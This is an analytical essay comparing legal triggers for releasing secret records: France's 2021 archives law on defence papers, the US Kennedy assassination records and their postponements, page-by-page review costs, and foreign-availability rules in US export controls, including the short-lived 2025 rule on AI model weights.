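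Since 2008 the French public has generally had a right to see defence secrets fifty years after the date of the latest paper in the file. The Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021) extends that period for four categories of record until an event occurs. It also declassifies documents automatically on the day they open, whereas officials previously had to declassify old papers one at a time. Most defence secrets therefore now open at fifty years without any official having to act.

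US officials can also tie a document's release to an event, but this cannot keep the document secret beyond the maximum period. In France, the fifty years are a minimum for these records, and the law sets no maximum.

### What must happen, and who decides that it has

| Records | Event that ends the extension | Certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical features of military sites, civil nuclear plants, large dams, embassies, consulates and places of detention | The site, and others like it, leave that use | Whoever publishes the official act recording this |
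| Design of military equipment and procedures for using it | The armed forces stop using it | The armed forces, with a list kept by the defence minister |
| Procedures and technical capabilities of intelligence services | They lose their "operational value" | Not named |
| Organisation, deployment and protection of the nuclear deterrent | They lose their "operational value" | Not named |

The requirement of a published act came from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises the government on bills. The court wanted precise limits because disclosing a protected document can be a crime. According to its *Avis sur une lettre rectificative au projet de loi* (2021), the government would have to create such an act by regulation for any type of site that lacked one.

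Closing a site may not be enough to open its plans. If France still uses another fort built on the same model, the plans of the abandoned one stay closed. The date depends on whichever building stays in service longest, much as a condition tied to a judge's colleagues depends on the last survivor. The law clumsily joins the site and similar sites with "or", so a reader could think that the end of either one's use is enough, but the Senate's culture committee understood the aim as protecting the buildings still in service.

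The rule for weapons is easier to apply. The defence minister lists the equipment concerned and must revise the list every year, another change that the Conseil d'État wanted. An archivist can look up a missile on the list, and each revision gives the ministry a chance to notice that the army has retired it.

No list or published act shows when an intelligence method has lost its operational value, so the archive has to ask the service that wrote the document, or its successor. Outsiders can often see that a fort is empty, but only someone who knows the service's current methods can tell whether an old one would still work. The law treats the loss of value as an event, but in practice it works like a review trigger.

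The government had also wanted to extend closure for the army's operational plans. The Conseil d'État refused because it thought nobody could seriously argue that a plan not updated for fifty years was still dangerous. An update starts a new fifty-year period, and a regular check of the plan's operational value can count as one. The arrangement is neat because the plans that officials neglect are probably the ones they no longer use, and those open by default. But a routine check could keep a harmless plan closed.

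Parliament added a further condition at the request of two deputies, who drafted it with associations of archivists and historians. *Amendement n° CL225* (Fuchs and Balanant, 2021) limited the extension to documents whose disclosure would harm the interests that the fifty-year rule protects. The specifications of a boiler in a working barracks could therefore open at fifty years. But the condition can only shorten the closure period, so the extension ends after the event even if the document is still dangerous.

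### The culture committee's objections

Ouzoulias, the senator who wrote the culture committee's opinion on the bill, agreed that the four categories needed special care but objected to closing them without an end date. A doctoral student cannot wait indefinitely for a main source, and the committee feared that researchers would gradually abandon some subjects. It also saw a constitutional problem, because access to public archives is a constitutional right in France and parliament cannot judge whether a limit on it is proportionate if officials will later decide how long it lasts.

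Those officials would often work for the ministry with an interest in secrecy, and the committee thought they would probably be too cautious when an archive asked about a defence paper whose value was declining. The archive would also have to find the right office for a paper more than fifty years old, and the office that closes a site may not be the one that drew its plans. Some offices might never reply. The commission that hears complaints about refused access expected this too. It receives only a few appeals a year about archives and did not want many more, especially as it never sees the disputed documents.

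Authorities might never publish an act declaring a site out of use. The committee found that they have no general duty to do so, and that some prefer not to. They may want to keep control of the land, or a local council may want the state to keep paying for upkeep. An empty fort could therefore count as in use for decades. The committee expected officials to write some of these acts only after a reader had asked for the plans and the archive had asked for the act. In those cases, the file would open because a reader had asked for it.

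A death is a much better trigger in this respect, because the interested party normally controls neither its date nor its official record. A ministry, by contrast, can delay the paperwork for a disused site and, at least with weapons, decide when the use ends.

The committee's last complaint about certification was that the bill set no test for operational value. Two ministries could reach opposite conclusions about similar documents, and a court would have little basis for reviewing either conclusion.

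The dispute concerned a fairly small share of the records. The committee's opinion estimates that the extension could affect about 60,000 documents from 1940 to 1970, or roughly 10% of the defence archive's holdings. In debate, Ouzoulias described the 60,000 as part of some 600,000 classified items more than fifty years old, so the 10% is probably a share of those items, not of all the archive's holdings. The share at the National Archives was slightly lower.

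He also told the committee that the defence archive had an inventory of the 60,000, although the public could not see it. Yet in December that year, the archive's notice *Accès archives classifiées* (Service historique de la Défense, 2021) described the work of identifying the documents as still under way. Archives were already applying the new closure periods to readers' requests, even though archivists had not finished working out which documents those periods covered.

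### The government's reply and the Constitutional Council

Untermaier asked the prime minister in a written question, *Limitation de l'accès aux archives publiques*, whether the government would reconsider the triggers. The culture ministry replied in September 2021, after the law had passed, that it would not. It argued that the extension would be exceptional and would last only until the records had "objectively" lost all sensitivity.

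That is a strong claim even for an empty fort, and a stronger one for intelligence methods and the nuclear deterrent, where the trigger depends on an official's judgment. The ministry's list of safeguards was more convincing. Anyone may ask to see a closed document early. If officials refuse, an administrative judge can read the document before ruling and can have the defence secrets commission consulted on a classified one. Ouzoulias had told his committee that about 90% of researchers' requests for early access succeed, though he did not give a separate rate for the four categories. These safeguards help readers who know what to ask for and have time to go to court, but nobody can learn from them when a file will open.

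Opponents had hoped the Constitutional Council, which can strike down laws before they take effect, would reject the extension. In June 2021, in a separate case about secrecy rules, a judicial adviser at the Conseil d'État had proposed much narrower limits. According to the campaign group Collectif « Accès aux archives publiques » (2021), he would have allowed longer closure only for military equipment and infrastructure, and only where there was a grave threat to the nation's fundamental interests. The group concluded that the bill went too far and risked rejection.

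The council issued decision 2021-822 DC on 30 July. The law printed in the Journal officiel marks a different provision as unconstitutional and keeps the archives article, including its rules on intelligence records, so the council allowed all four extensions to take effect. The printed law does not include the council's reasons or show whether the council attached a condition on how officials must interpret the article.

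### The Zoé reactor

The culture committee also argued that an event trigger could open some records too early. Its example was Zoé, France's first nuclear reactor. Zoé stopped running in 1976 and the authorities decommissioned it in 1978, but they do not expect to finish dismantling it until 2034.

If the end of use is the trigger, the event happened in 1978, but a technical drawing from 1948 would still stay closed for fifty years, until 1998. Ouzoulias checked with the archive of France's atomic energy commission, which confirmed that the reactor's papers would be available. At the committee's hearings, military officials conceded that it would be unreasonable to release the plans of even a very primitive reactor.

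Ouzoulias worried that a group such as Islamic State could use the plans to build a reactor and produce material for a bomb. He said nobody had imagined this in 1978. If he was right, the plans became more sensitive after the programme ended. A model in which sensitivity halves every few years cannot describe such a rise, and an official who picks a release trigger in advance can hardly allow for it.

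The committee did not assess how much the drawings would help a group that also needed uranium, money and engineers, so the danger may be smaller than it suggested. But the example does show that a reactor's plans can help someone attack or rob the site, and can also help someone build a copy. Taking the reactor apart ends only the first risk, because the drawings will be as useful to a builder in 2035 as they were in 1975.

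The committee's proposal to keep site plans closed until dismantling was complete therefore looks odd. It would suit a reactor that still contains radioactive material, but it doesn't address the fear that someone could copy the reactor, which was the committee's reason for raising Zoé.

The same difficulty arises with weapons. According to the committee, the extension covers papers that would help an enemy disable a defensive weapon or reproduce military equipment. Once the French army retires a missile, knowing how to jam it no longer endangers French soldiers, though it might endanger another army that still uses the missile. But instructions for making the missile remain useful. For the worst cases, French law instead closes papers permanently. This rule already covered other weapons of mass destruction, and the 2021 law added radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material.

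The vaguest of the triggers, a technique's loss of operational value, may therefore fit the harm best, because it is close to asking whether anyone could still use the document to cause harm. But an outsider cannot check whether a technique still has operational value. An outsider can easily check whether a fort is in use, but that reveals less about whether its plans are dangerous. Officials can also misjudge the danger if they consider only a technique's value to their own service, since a method that French spies have abandoned may still work for a criminal.

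### A cap with renewals

The committee proposed that documents in the four categories open after seventy-five years at the latest, unless the service that produced a document asked for that specific document to stay closed for another ten. The national archives administration would decide, after consulting the defence secrets commission if the document was classified. The service could repeat the request every ten years without limit.

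Until then, an archive that wanted to open a file had to find out whether an event had occurred. Under the proposal, a service that wanted to keep the file closed after seventy-five years would have to justify doing so. Ouzoulias thought this would leave few documents closed, and a reader could challenge each renewal.

Ouzoulias compared the plan to American practice, saying that documents there open after thirty years unless an agency selects them to stay closed. Obama's order uses different periods, but it also requires officials to act if they want a document to stay secret longer.

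The Senate's law committee, which had main responsibility for the bill, was not persuaded. Agnès Canayer, one of the two senators reporting for it, said a seventy-five-year period would delay access by twenty-five years, although some files could open much sooner under the event triggers. She accepted that events were less certain but thought they gave officials more freedom to release papers that had lost their value. She also expected the ten-year renewals to burden the services.

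Her first point is a good argument against a flat seventy-five-year rule, but the amendment did not propose one. It kept the events as a way to open a file before the cap. If *D* is the year of the latest paper in the file and *E* is the year of the event, a file that still meets the harm condition opens under the enacted law in

max(*D* + 50, *E*)

and under the committee's version, without a renewal, in

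min(max(*D* + 50, *E*), *D* + 75)

The table applies both rules to a file whose latest paper dates from 1970.

| Event | Law of 2021 | Committee's cap | Flat 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2045 |
| 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | 2045 |
| 2060 | 2060 | 2045, or later if renewed | 2045 |
| Nobody ever certifies it | No date | 2045, or later if renewed | 2045 |

If the event comes within seventy-five years, the two versions give the same date, provided they define the event in the same way. Their definitions differed slightly for sites, because the committee added a condition about dismantling that could delay some files. The cap makes a difference when the event comes after seventy-five years or nobody certifies it, which was the committee's main worry. Canayer may have misread the amendment because the committee itself described the cap as replacing the open-ended periods.

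Her objection to the workload is harder to judge. Ouzoulias pointed out that several dozen archivists at the defence archive had declassified a million items in two years. At that pace, they could declassify 60,000 in about six weeks. But he also wanted each renewal to rest on an analysis of the current threat, which takes far longer than stamping a page. Still, the services would have twenty-five years to do this, from the fiftieth year to the seventy-fifth, and he thought a few years would be enough. He was willing to lower the cap to sixty years, while another senator had suggested a hundred.

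Senator Sylvie Robert asked what would stop the renewals from going on forever. Ouzoulias relied on the reader's right to appeal. That may be a weak check if the reader cannot see the document and the service says only that the document still matters. A limit on the number of renewals would be a firmer check, but it would eventually require the release of a document like the Zoé plans.

If the cap had applied from the start, the 1948 drawing would have opened in 2023, after seventy-five years, unless its keepers had renewed the closure. They would have had to renew it again in 2033 to keep the drawing closed until the end of dismantling. The amendment also could not have closed papers that were already open, because it exempts unclassified or formally declassified documents whose fifty years had ended before it took effect. It does cover documents from the same years that were still classified,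 so two papers of the same age can have different rules because an official once declassified one of them.

Parliament did not adopt the cap. Deputies and senators met on 9 July 2021 to settle their differences over the bill but, according to the Assemblée nationale, could not agree on a common text. The enacted law reflects two of the committee's smaller proposals. Archives must tell readers which closure periods apply and that they have a right to ask for early access, although for the four categories an archivist can often give only the name of an event. The extension for intelligence records also covers only documents that "reveal" a method, whereas the bill had covered any document about one. Ouzoulias explained that a procedure everyone knows needs no protection, citing what viewers can see in the spy series *Le Bureau des légendes*.

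Some of the difficulty comes from waiting fifty years to ask whether a record is still sensitive. Ouzoulias described how the staff of Operation Daguet, France's part in the 1991 Gulf War, handed over all their records within three years of its end and marked which ones could be declassified. They had run the operation and could still explain why a paper was sensitive. In *Un an d'actualités juridiques*, a presentation to French archivists, Bédague (2021) reports that the government now instructs officials to mark classified documents with the date their secrecy ends and to separate them within the file before transfer. Archivists should have less to search for in newer files, but they will still have to find someone who can say whether a method has lost its operational value.

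## Opening when a reviewer finds that the risk has fallen

A review trigger lets a reviewer judge how sensitive a record is now, rather than rely on a guess made decades earlier. The reviewer knows who has died, which wars have ended and what has already become public.

A reviewer can also open part of a record and black out, or redact, the rest. The US government's collection of records on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy runs to about five million pages. According to the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records Processing Project* (2021), about 94% of the records were open in full by then, 5.9% were open with redactions, and 0.1% were closed entirely. Without redactions, officials would have had to open or close each of the partly open documents as a whole.

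All this assumes that there are enough reviewers, that they lose something by keeping a harmless record closed, and that they apply a stated test. The Kennedy records are a good check on those assumptions because Congress wrote a test into law and agencies spent years applying it.

### A deadline with an exception

Oliver Stone's film *JFK* caused a public outcry about secret files on the assassination, and in 1992 Congress passed a law to open them. The law set up an independent five-member board with the power to force the release of top secret records (The Nation, 2025). The board worked from 1994 to 1998. It released roughly four million pages, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of the JFK Releases 2023* (2023). The foundation is an expert source, since it runs a searchable database of the records, but it is hardly neutral because it has sued the government to open the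 rest.

The board let agencies postpone the release of some passages. Those postponements were to end on 26 October 2017, twenty-five years after the law took effect. The president could extend them only by certifying that disclosure threatened an identifiable harm to military defence, intelligence operations, law enforcement or foreign relations, and that the harm was "of such gravity that it outweighs the public interest in disclosure". The law therefore combined a time trigger with a review, and opening was the default. John Tunheim, the judge who had chaired the board, told Just Security he had assumed that 25 years would be long enough for the government to release everything.

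Two presidents instead signed five postponements:

| Date | President | Main reason | Closed until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2017 | Trump | Agencies were to check their redactions again | April 2018 |
| 26 April 2018 | Trump | National security | 26 October 2021 |
| 22 October 2021 | Biden | The pandemic had slowed the review | 15 December 2022 |
| 15 December 2022 | Biden | Some redactions met the test, others needed more work | No date for the first group, 30 June 2023 for the second |
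| 30 June 2023 | Biden | The remaining redactions met the test | No date |

Three of the five were meant at least partly to give officials time to finish reviewing. Records therefore stayed closed because reviewers lacked time, even under a law that was supposed to open them if nobody objected.

### What the FBI's reviewers checked

In August 2017, two months before the deadline, the National Archives examined the FBI's first requests to postpone the release of passages in 7,469 documents. The Archives' memo is among the court papers in the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Appellants' Excerpts of Record* (2024). Archives staff thought the redactions were consistent across documents but doubted that the FBI had applied the law's test.

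Of those documents, 6,097 came from files on organised crime, and the FBI proposed to release nothing new from them. Staff found no sign that the FBI had tried to learn which informants in these files were still alive. They checked a sample, mostly from one man's file, and identified dead sources in seven instances.

The FBI also wanted to hide the names of living people whom its agents had only mentioned, citing possible harassment or violent retribution. The memo's author found it "difficult to imagine" how a name in a file about events more than fifty years old could put anyone at risk. The board had routinely agreed to hide the bare code numbers of informants for only ten years. The FBI said it no longer sought to protect these numbers, but staff found scores of them still blacked out.

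Even so, the National Archives recommended postponing everything on the FBI's list for a year because too little time remained to check so many records, so the FBI's poor work in effect gained it time.

A reviewer might keep a name closed after the risk has fallen because releasing it could end the reviewer's career if someone is hurt, while withholding a dead man's name carries no penalty and will probably go unnoticed. Writing the test into law does not change this if an agency can satisfy it by repeating its wording. The Department of Defense (2018) told the National Archives that "clear and convincing evidence" supported its postponements, and that the records revealed sources and methods still in use. That may have been true of some of the records, but the department made the claim about the whole group.

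### Making agencies defend each redaction

Biden's 2021 postponement came with a stricter procedure:

1. By 15 December 2021, an agency that wanted to keep a passage closed had to submit a letter signed by its head, an index giving reasons for each record, and a date for each record.
2. The National Archives then reviewed every redaction. It consulted the Defense Department about military harm, the Director of National Intelligence about intelligence, the Justice Department about law enforcement, and the State Department about foreign relations.
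3. If the National Archives disagreed with a redaction, the agency could withdraw it or take the dispute to the president with an explanation.
4. Anything that no agency had asked to keep closed would open on 15 December 2022.

The second step was flawed because, when the Defense Department proposed a redaction on military grounds, the National Archives had to consult the same department that had requested it. But the procedure did make closure harder, since an agency had to write a justification and might have to defend it before the president.

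About three-quarters of the 19,045 documents released in 2018 still contained redactions, the Press Herald reports. In the review that ended in December 2022, agencies examined almost 16,000 records and concluded that more than 70% could be released in full, according to Biden's memorandum, *Certifications Regarding Disclosure of Information in Certain Records Related to the Assassination* (Federal Register, 2022). If the sensitivity of a file halves every ten years, it would have fallen by just over a quarter in the nearly five years between the two releases, which is unlikely to explain so large a change.

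The new procedure is a better explanation. The National Archives (2022) called it the first review under the act that agencies had carried out jointly, one redaction at a time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of documents were not identical and agencies had already reviewed many of them before. Still, the comparison suggests that the outcome of a review depends heavily on who has to justify what to whom.

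### Asked for dates, agencies wrote conditions

In 2017, guidance that the National Archives helped write asked government agencies to give, when possible, a date or an "independently verifiable event" on which each record could open. The 2021 instructions, described in the National Archives' *Agency Postponement Documentation*, required a specific date for every record. Agencies had to give the date when they expected closure to become unnecessary or, failing that, the date when they would next review the record.

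The agencies put their answers in documents called Transparency Plans. Biden accepted the plans, which his December 2022 memorandum described as containing "event-based or circumstance-based conditions". He told the National Declassification Center, a unit of the National Archives, to use the plans in its future reviews.

Five agencies wrote plans. The Mary Ferrell Foundation has published two sets of counts, one in a table that it revised in December 2023 and another in the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of the JFK Releases 2025* (2025):

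| Plan | What it mostly kept closed | Documents, 2023 table | Documents, 2025 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | People, CIA locations, details of operations | 3,649 | 3,538 |
| FBI | Names of confidential sources | 105 | 95 |
| State Department | Joint programmes with the CIA and FBI | 30 | 29 |
| Defense Department | Sources used by the National Security Agency | 313 | 66 |
| National Archives | Social Security numbers of living people | 358 | 208 |
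| Total | | 4,455 | 3,936 |

Both totals count some documents more than once because several agencies claimed them. Some documents had also opened in full after the agencies listed them. The foundation later corrected the number still redacted after 2023 to about 2,500. The National Archives never published an official count, so readers could not know how many records were still subject to these conditions.

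The FBI's plan came closest to what Biden had asked for. The FBI undertook to check every two years whether its sources had died, to release the names of those who had, and to release all the names by 16 December 2042 at the latest. Historians can plan around that final date, though 2042 may seem far too late for a murder in 1963.

Under its plan, the CIA would release the name of an officer or agent after the person died or the government officially acknowledged the connection. If nobody could confirm a death, the CIA would wait until 100 years after the person's birth. According to the foundation's complaint, even then the CIA would first discuss the name with the National Archives and might carry out a risk assessment, so the person's death would start a review and not necessarily open the record.

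Most of the Defense Department's records would stay closed until the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, determined that a source or method was no longer in use and that release presented no risk. Records about a foreign partner would stay closed until the partnership formally ended and the partner had left its security agreement with the United States or an alliance to which both belonged. The Mary Ferrell Foundation concluded that records involving NATO countries would stay closed until NATO dissolved. The wording it quotes might allow release after just one country left, but that probably won't happen soon either.

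The State Department's condition was the weakest. Its records would open when the department "completes a risk assessment that determines a very minimal likelihood" of harm to sources, methods and foreign relations. This is a review with no set date, although the plan presents it as an event. The department could delay it indefinitely, and nobody outside could check whether the likelihood of harm had become minimal.

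The State Department also replaced the law's test with a stricter one. Congress wanted officials to weigh the harm against the public interest, but the department's condition mentions only the harm. Suppose that releasing a passage has a 5% chance of damaging relations with an ally, and that the damage would matter ten times as much as the public's interest in reading the passage. The expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, or half the weight of the public interest. On one reasonable reading of the law, the passage should open. Under the State Department's condition, it would stay closed unless an official judged a 5% chance to be "very minimal".

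The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on secrecy, called the plans an important step forward and wanted similar triggers for all new categories of secret information (*PIDB Submits Letter to President Biden in Support of Transparency Plans*, 2023). It reasoned that choosing conditions early would spare later officials the expensive work that the Kennedy records had required.

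That is a good argument for writing conditions when an official creates a secret, since the official still knows what would make it harmless, but a weaker one for conditions that agencies wrote nearly sixty years later, when they had reread the records and could have decided whether to release them. The board also seems to have misjudged how many records the plans covered. It gave 2,545 as the number withheld in part under Biden's memorandum, but the National Archives attributed those withholdings to court seals, tax law and donors' terms, and said that postponement decisions under the president's power affected just under 4,400 records.

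### How the default changed

The foundation had sued in October 2022, arguing that the plans used weaker standards than the law allowed and let the agencies make a decision that belonged to the president. Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court in northern California, rejected those arguments in July 2023 and again in 2024.

The judge held that the law set a different standard for each stage. The requirement of "clear and convincing evidence", which the National Archives had accused the FBI of ignoring, applied to postponements that began with the board. After the 2017 deadline, the president could use any criteria he liked as long as his certification identified the harms named in the law. Biden's memoranda had done this, mostly by repeating the statute's words, without specifying which harm any particular record would cause. The judge also found that the law did not require periodic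 review of records postponed in this way.

His reading of the statute may well be right, but it left the test with little force. A president could satisfy the test with a general statement, and no court would then check whether a given page met it.

*Certification Regarding Disclosure of Information in Certain Records Related to the Assassination* (Federal Register, 2023) is the memorandum of 30 June 2023 that Biden called his "final certification" and the last that the act required. Congress had made opening the default, so the passages still under temporary postponement would have opened if he had signed nothing that day. After he signed, the default was continued closure until somebody found that a condition in a plan had been met, with exceptions such as the FBI's 2042 limit. Colleen Shogan, then head of the National Archives, said in a National Archives statement (2023) that the plans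 offered "a clear path forward" for timely release.

### Release by presidential order

The plans governed the records for less than two years. On 23 January 2025 President Trump declared that the redactions were no longer "consistent with the public interest". Good Morning America reported this alongside the CIA's December 2022 explanation that it needed to protect its employees, methods that spies still used and covert programmes still in effect. The records began to appear on 18 March. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reports in *Previously-Classified President John F. Kennedy Assassination Collection Records Now Released* that its director told those agencies to hand over every record in the collection without redactions.

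By the end of January 2026 the National Archives had posted 2,709 documents, or nearly 100,000 pages, more than half of them from the CIA. The Mary Ferrell Foundation found no "smoking gun" in the documents, and nearly all of them had appeared before with redactions, according to its *State of the JFK Releases 2026* (2026). The new text often named an agent, an operation or a foreign government, sometimes one that had already been widely guessed.

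One of the longer passages was a page and a half of a memo that Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, wrote in 1961 about reorganising the CIA. Agencies had kept the passage closed for 64 years. In it, Schlesinger complained that CIA staff working under cover often made up half the staff of a US embassy, and that the CIA's station chief could have more power than the ambassador. This did concern intelligence methods, so there was some reason to redact it. But the redaction also hid a White House criticism of the CIA, which was one of the agencies that decided how long to keep the passage closed.

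The records opened because a new president gave more weight to disclosure, whether or not any condition in the plans had been met. That makes it hard to say whether the agencies had exaggerated the danger. None of these accounts of the releases reports damage to an intelligence operation, but a government would be unlikely to announce it.

The release did harm people by exposing personal data, which the Associated Press' *A dump of JFK-related records reveals past CIA secrets* (2025) noted. The National Archives' plan had mostly protected Social Security numbers, which came up in the King case. The foundation had called that plan the most innocuous of the five and thought it covered more records than necessary. Yet this exposure was the clearest harm from opening the records without a careful reading, and it largely affected people who had worked for a congressional committee in the 1970s.

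A review would have caught most of those Social Security numbers without an intelligence expert, since a clerk can recognise one, and so can a computer if the scan is legible. An archive short of reviewers could use clerks or software to check every page for personal data and keep its specialists for the passages that need judgment.

Some records remain closed because no president can open them. Of the 515 documents that the National Archives withholds in full, 499 contain tax information, five are under court seal or grand jury secrecy, and eleven are restricted by donors' terms. The eleven include interviews with Jacqueline and Robert Kennedy, which are apparently closed until 2067. A few other documents still had redactions in April 2026, including a history of the CIA's Mexico City station. The foundation nevertheless judged that the government had largely met the goal of full release,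 though nearly nine years late, and that the part of its lawsuit about the plans was effectively moot.

### Who has to act

Under US President Reagan's 1982 order, officials who could not name a release date or event for a secret document marked it "Originating Agency's Determination Required", or OADR. The document then stayed secret by default until the agency that had created it decided otherwise, and the agency had no deadline for reviewing it. Later rules capped the secrecy of these documents at 25 years.

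Secrecy orders on inventions work the other way, because they expire unless they are renewed. If a patent application describes something that a defence agency considers dangerous to publish, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret. Under US patent law, the order normally lasts at most a year, and each yearly renewal requires the agency to determine that the national interest still requires secrecy.

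Both are review triggers, and the same reviewer could run either. They differ when the reviewer has more items than they can examine. Suppose an agency has 1,000 secret items and enough staff to examine 200 a year. The other 800 stay closed under OADR, but under the rule for inventions they open unless somebody signs to keep them closed.

In practice, an official probably signs the renewals. An agency that fears a mistake can renew 800 orders in an afternoon without reading any of them. Annual renewal guarantees that an official takes responsibility for each closure every year, but not that the official thinks about it. Reviewing each item properly would also take a lot of work. If those 1,000 items all needed twenty years of secrecy, the agency would have to make 19,000 renewal decisions. With renewals every ten years, as the French Senate's culture committee proposed for old defence papers,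 it would have to make 1,000.

An official who forgets to renew the secrecy of an outdated radio circuit does little harm, but the same lapse with instructions for a nerve agent could be disastrous. An archive could reasonably release the first kind of record unless someone renews its secrecy, and keep the second kind closed unless a reviewer approves its release, provided it identifies the dangerous records before its reviewers fall behind.

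### What review costs

Reviewing records page by page takes a long time. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that the National Security Agency had 46 million pages of older secret records due for automatic declassification by the end of that year, which the agency said would need "close and careful review". At two minutes a page, reading them all once would take about 1.5 million hours, a year's work for more than 800 people. An agency with that much to review must read quickly, miss the deadline or exempt whole categories without reading them. The agency had already exempted another 4.5 million pages because they concerned its core capabilities and vulnerabilities.

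French law opened most defence secrets after 50 years, or after 100 if disclosure could endanger people named in them, but from 2011 the prime minister's rules also required officials to review and declassify each document first. Archivists and historians challenged this in court. The Conseil d'État's *Access to “classified defence” archives must be possible with no prior procedures* explains that the judges annulled the procedure because the law opened these records automatically and the prime minister could not add a condition.

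If forty archivists declassified the defence archive's million items in two years, each handled about sixty items every working day, besides finding the boxes and putting them back. Nobody can seriously reassess military secrets at that pace. For most documents, the archivists probably just stamped the pages, and readers had to wait while they did it.

The Kennedy records needed a different kind of repeated work. Between 2017 and 2023, the National Archives posted documents from the collection in fifteen batches. The Mary Ferrell Foundation counted 71,871 postings but only 37,133 distinct documents, an average of about two postings per document. Some documents appeared four or five times, usually with a few more words visible. Many of those small changes meant that someone had reviewed the same pages and argued over the same names again.

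One of these documents was a two-page FBI memo from November 1963 about an operation involving a Soviet officer. The copy held by a Senate committee came out in 2018, 2022 and 2023, each time with slightly less blacked out. The CIA's copy had been open in full since 1998. The reviewers had apparently judged the memo by its contents, and they would have learned more by searching earlier releases than by rereading it.

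## Opening when the same capability is available elsewhere

An availability trigger would have opened the Senate committee's copy of the two-page FBI memo in 1998, as soon as someone noticed the CIA's copy was already open.

The argument for such a trigger is that an archive closes an item to prevent harm, and closure prevents little harm once people can get the same information or capability elsewhere. This argument appeals to many people who think about AI models because rival developers keep building similar ones.

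When the same material or capability is available elsewhere, closure no longer prevents harm, but it can still serve other purposes. An archive that has promised a donor to keep her letters closed for thirty years should probably keep its word even if copies turn up at an auction. A company may keep a model's weights closed to protect its business, even if other models have the same capability.

The claim that closure prevents little harm is more doubtful. It was true of the FBI memo because the two copies were identical and anyone could read the open one. It is less clearly true when the other source is only similar, costs a lot, reaches fewer people or might disappear.

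Even if closure prevents almost no harm, the decision to end it depends on whether openness is the default. An archive that treats openness as normal should open a file once the reason for closing it has gone. A company that never promised to publish a model can reasonably require some benefit before releasing it, because release cannot be undone.

### Foreign availability in US export controls

American exporters need a licence to sell certain goods, software and technology abroad, partly to keep rival states from gaining a military advantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. Under BIS's *Part 768*, the government normally lifts a national security control if there is "foreign availability", meaning that foreign buyers can get a comparable item anyway.

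The Secretary of Commerce is the certifier and must find that the item meets four criteria:

- The country in question makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- The source is outside US jurisdiction.
- The quantity is large enough to make the US control ineffective. For a rival state, that means enough to meet its military needs.
- The quality is comparable. The two items must be alike in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

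Suppose the United States controls a night-vision camera because soldiers can use it at long range. A foreign camera with an equally sharp picture but half the range would fail the quality test. A foreign workshop that made ten excellent cameras a year would fail the quantity test if the army needed thousands.

Anyone can start the process by submitting evidence, such as advertisements, sales receipts, manuals or an eyewitness report of the item in use. The Secretary must decide within four months of the start of the assessment. No comparable deadline applies when a French reader wants the plans of a disused fort.

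The rules also guard against some abuses of the trigger. An exporter refused a licence can ask for approval of that one sale on grounds of foreign availability, but the Secretary will not let such sales add up to the quantity that would defeat the control. The president can keep a control in place despite a finding of availability, but only for six months, or eighteen if negotiations to end the foreign supply are making progress. If the negotiations fail, the control ends. This limit is much firmer than the one on the Kennedy records, whose release presidents could postpone repeatedly.

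Exporters seem to use this so little that it is hard to say how well it works. In an undated notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, BIS expected two respondents, each spending an average of 255 hours on the paperwork. As of June 2026, the rules still list Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members, among the "controlled countries".

Parts of the test also make little sense for model weights. One downloadable copy can supply everyone with the computers to run it, so the quantity criterion would almost always be met. BIS can restore a control if a foreign factory stops production, and diplomats can ask a government to stop its exports, but neither can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The rules exempt certain encryption products from mandatory availability reviews. The rules include no reason for this, but encryption software is similarly easy to copy.

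### The 2025 rule on exporting model weights

In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The newsletter article *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* reports that BIS thought fewer than five models in the world exceeded this threshold.

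The rule did not cover weights that a developer had already published. It also exempted models that somebody had made by training an open-weight model further, up to a limit. The National Law Review gives the limit as 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever is higher. If *X* is the number of operations used to train that model, the limit is

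max(2.5 × 10²⁵, 0.25 × *X*)

| Training of the most advanced open-weight model | Extra training exempt from control |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 × 10²⁶ operations | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 × 10²⁶ operations | 1 × 10²⁶ |

Once the largest open-weight model passed 10²⁶ operations, each larger release would loosen the control for everyone who built on open models. The rule was quick to apply because no official had to find that the new model was comparable in quality, but the number of training operations is a rough guide to danger. Two models trained with the same number of operations can have very different skills if one learned mostly from poetry and the other from chemistry papers.

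*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". Oddly, a company needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad but not to publish them to the whole world. The rule could still have affected where a company sent its weights, though, because a company that sells access to a model has a strong commercial reason not to give them away.

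The question was never settled because the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the rule as defunct (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

### Why a leak does not open a secret

The US rules on classified documents take the opposite approach. Under Obama's order, classified information "shall not be declassified automatically" when somebody discloses identical or similar information without permission, so a leaked cable remains classified even if a newspaper prints it in full.

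The order doesn't give reasons, but two are easy to infer. Readers of a leaked cable may suspect a forgery, and foreign governments can pretend not to have seen it, but declassification would confirm that it is real. Automatic declassification would also let a leaker decide what the government publishes. A spy could print one stolen page and free officials elsewhere to release every matching page.

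A leak may also be less complete than it looks, because "similar" information can lack an important detail, such as the date of an operation. The order addresses a related problem by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the individual items do not. For example, ten published facts about a submarine might together show where it patrols.

Under the order, a leak does not "automatically" declassify a document, but officials can still choose to declassify it. The order also forbids them to keep information secret to delay the release of something that needs no protection. A leak should therefore prompt a review. The International Council on Archives makes a similar distinction in its check for *lawfully* public facts.

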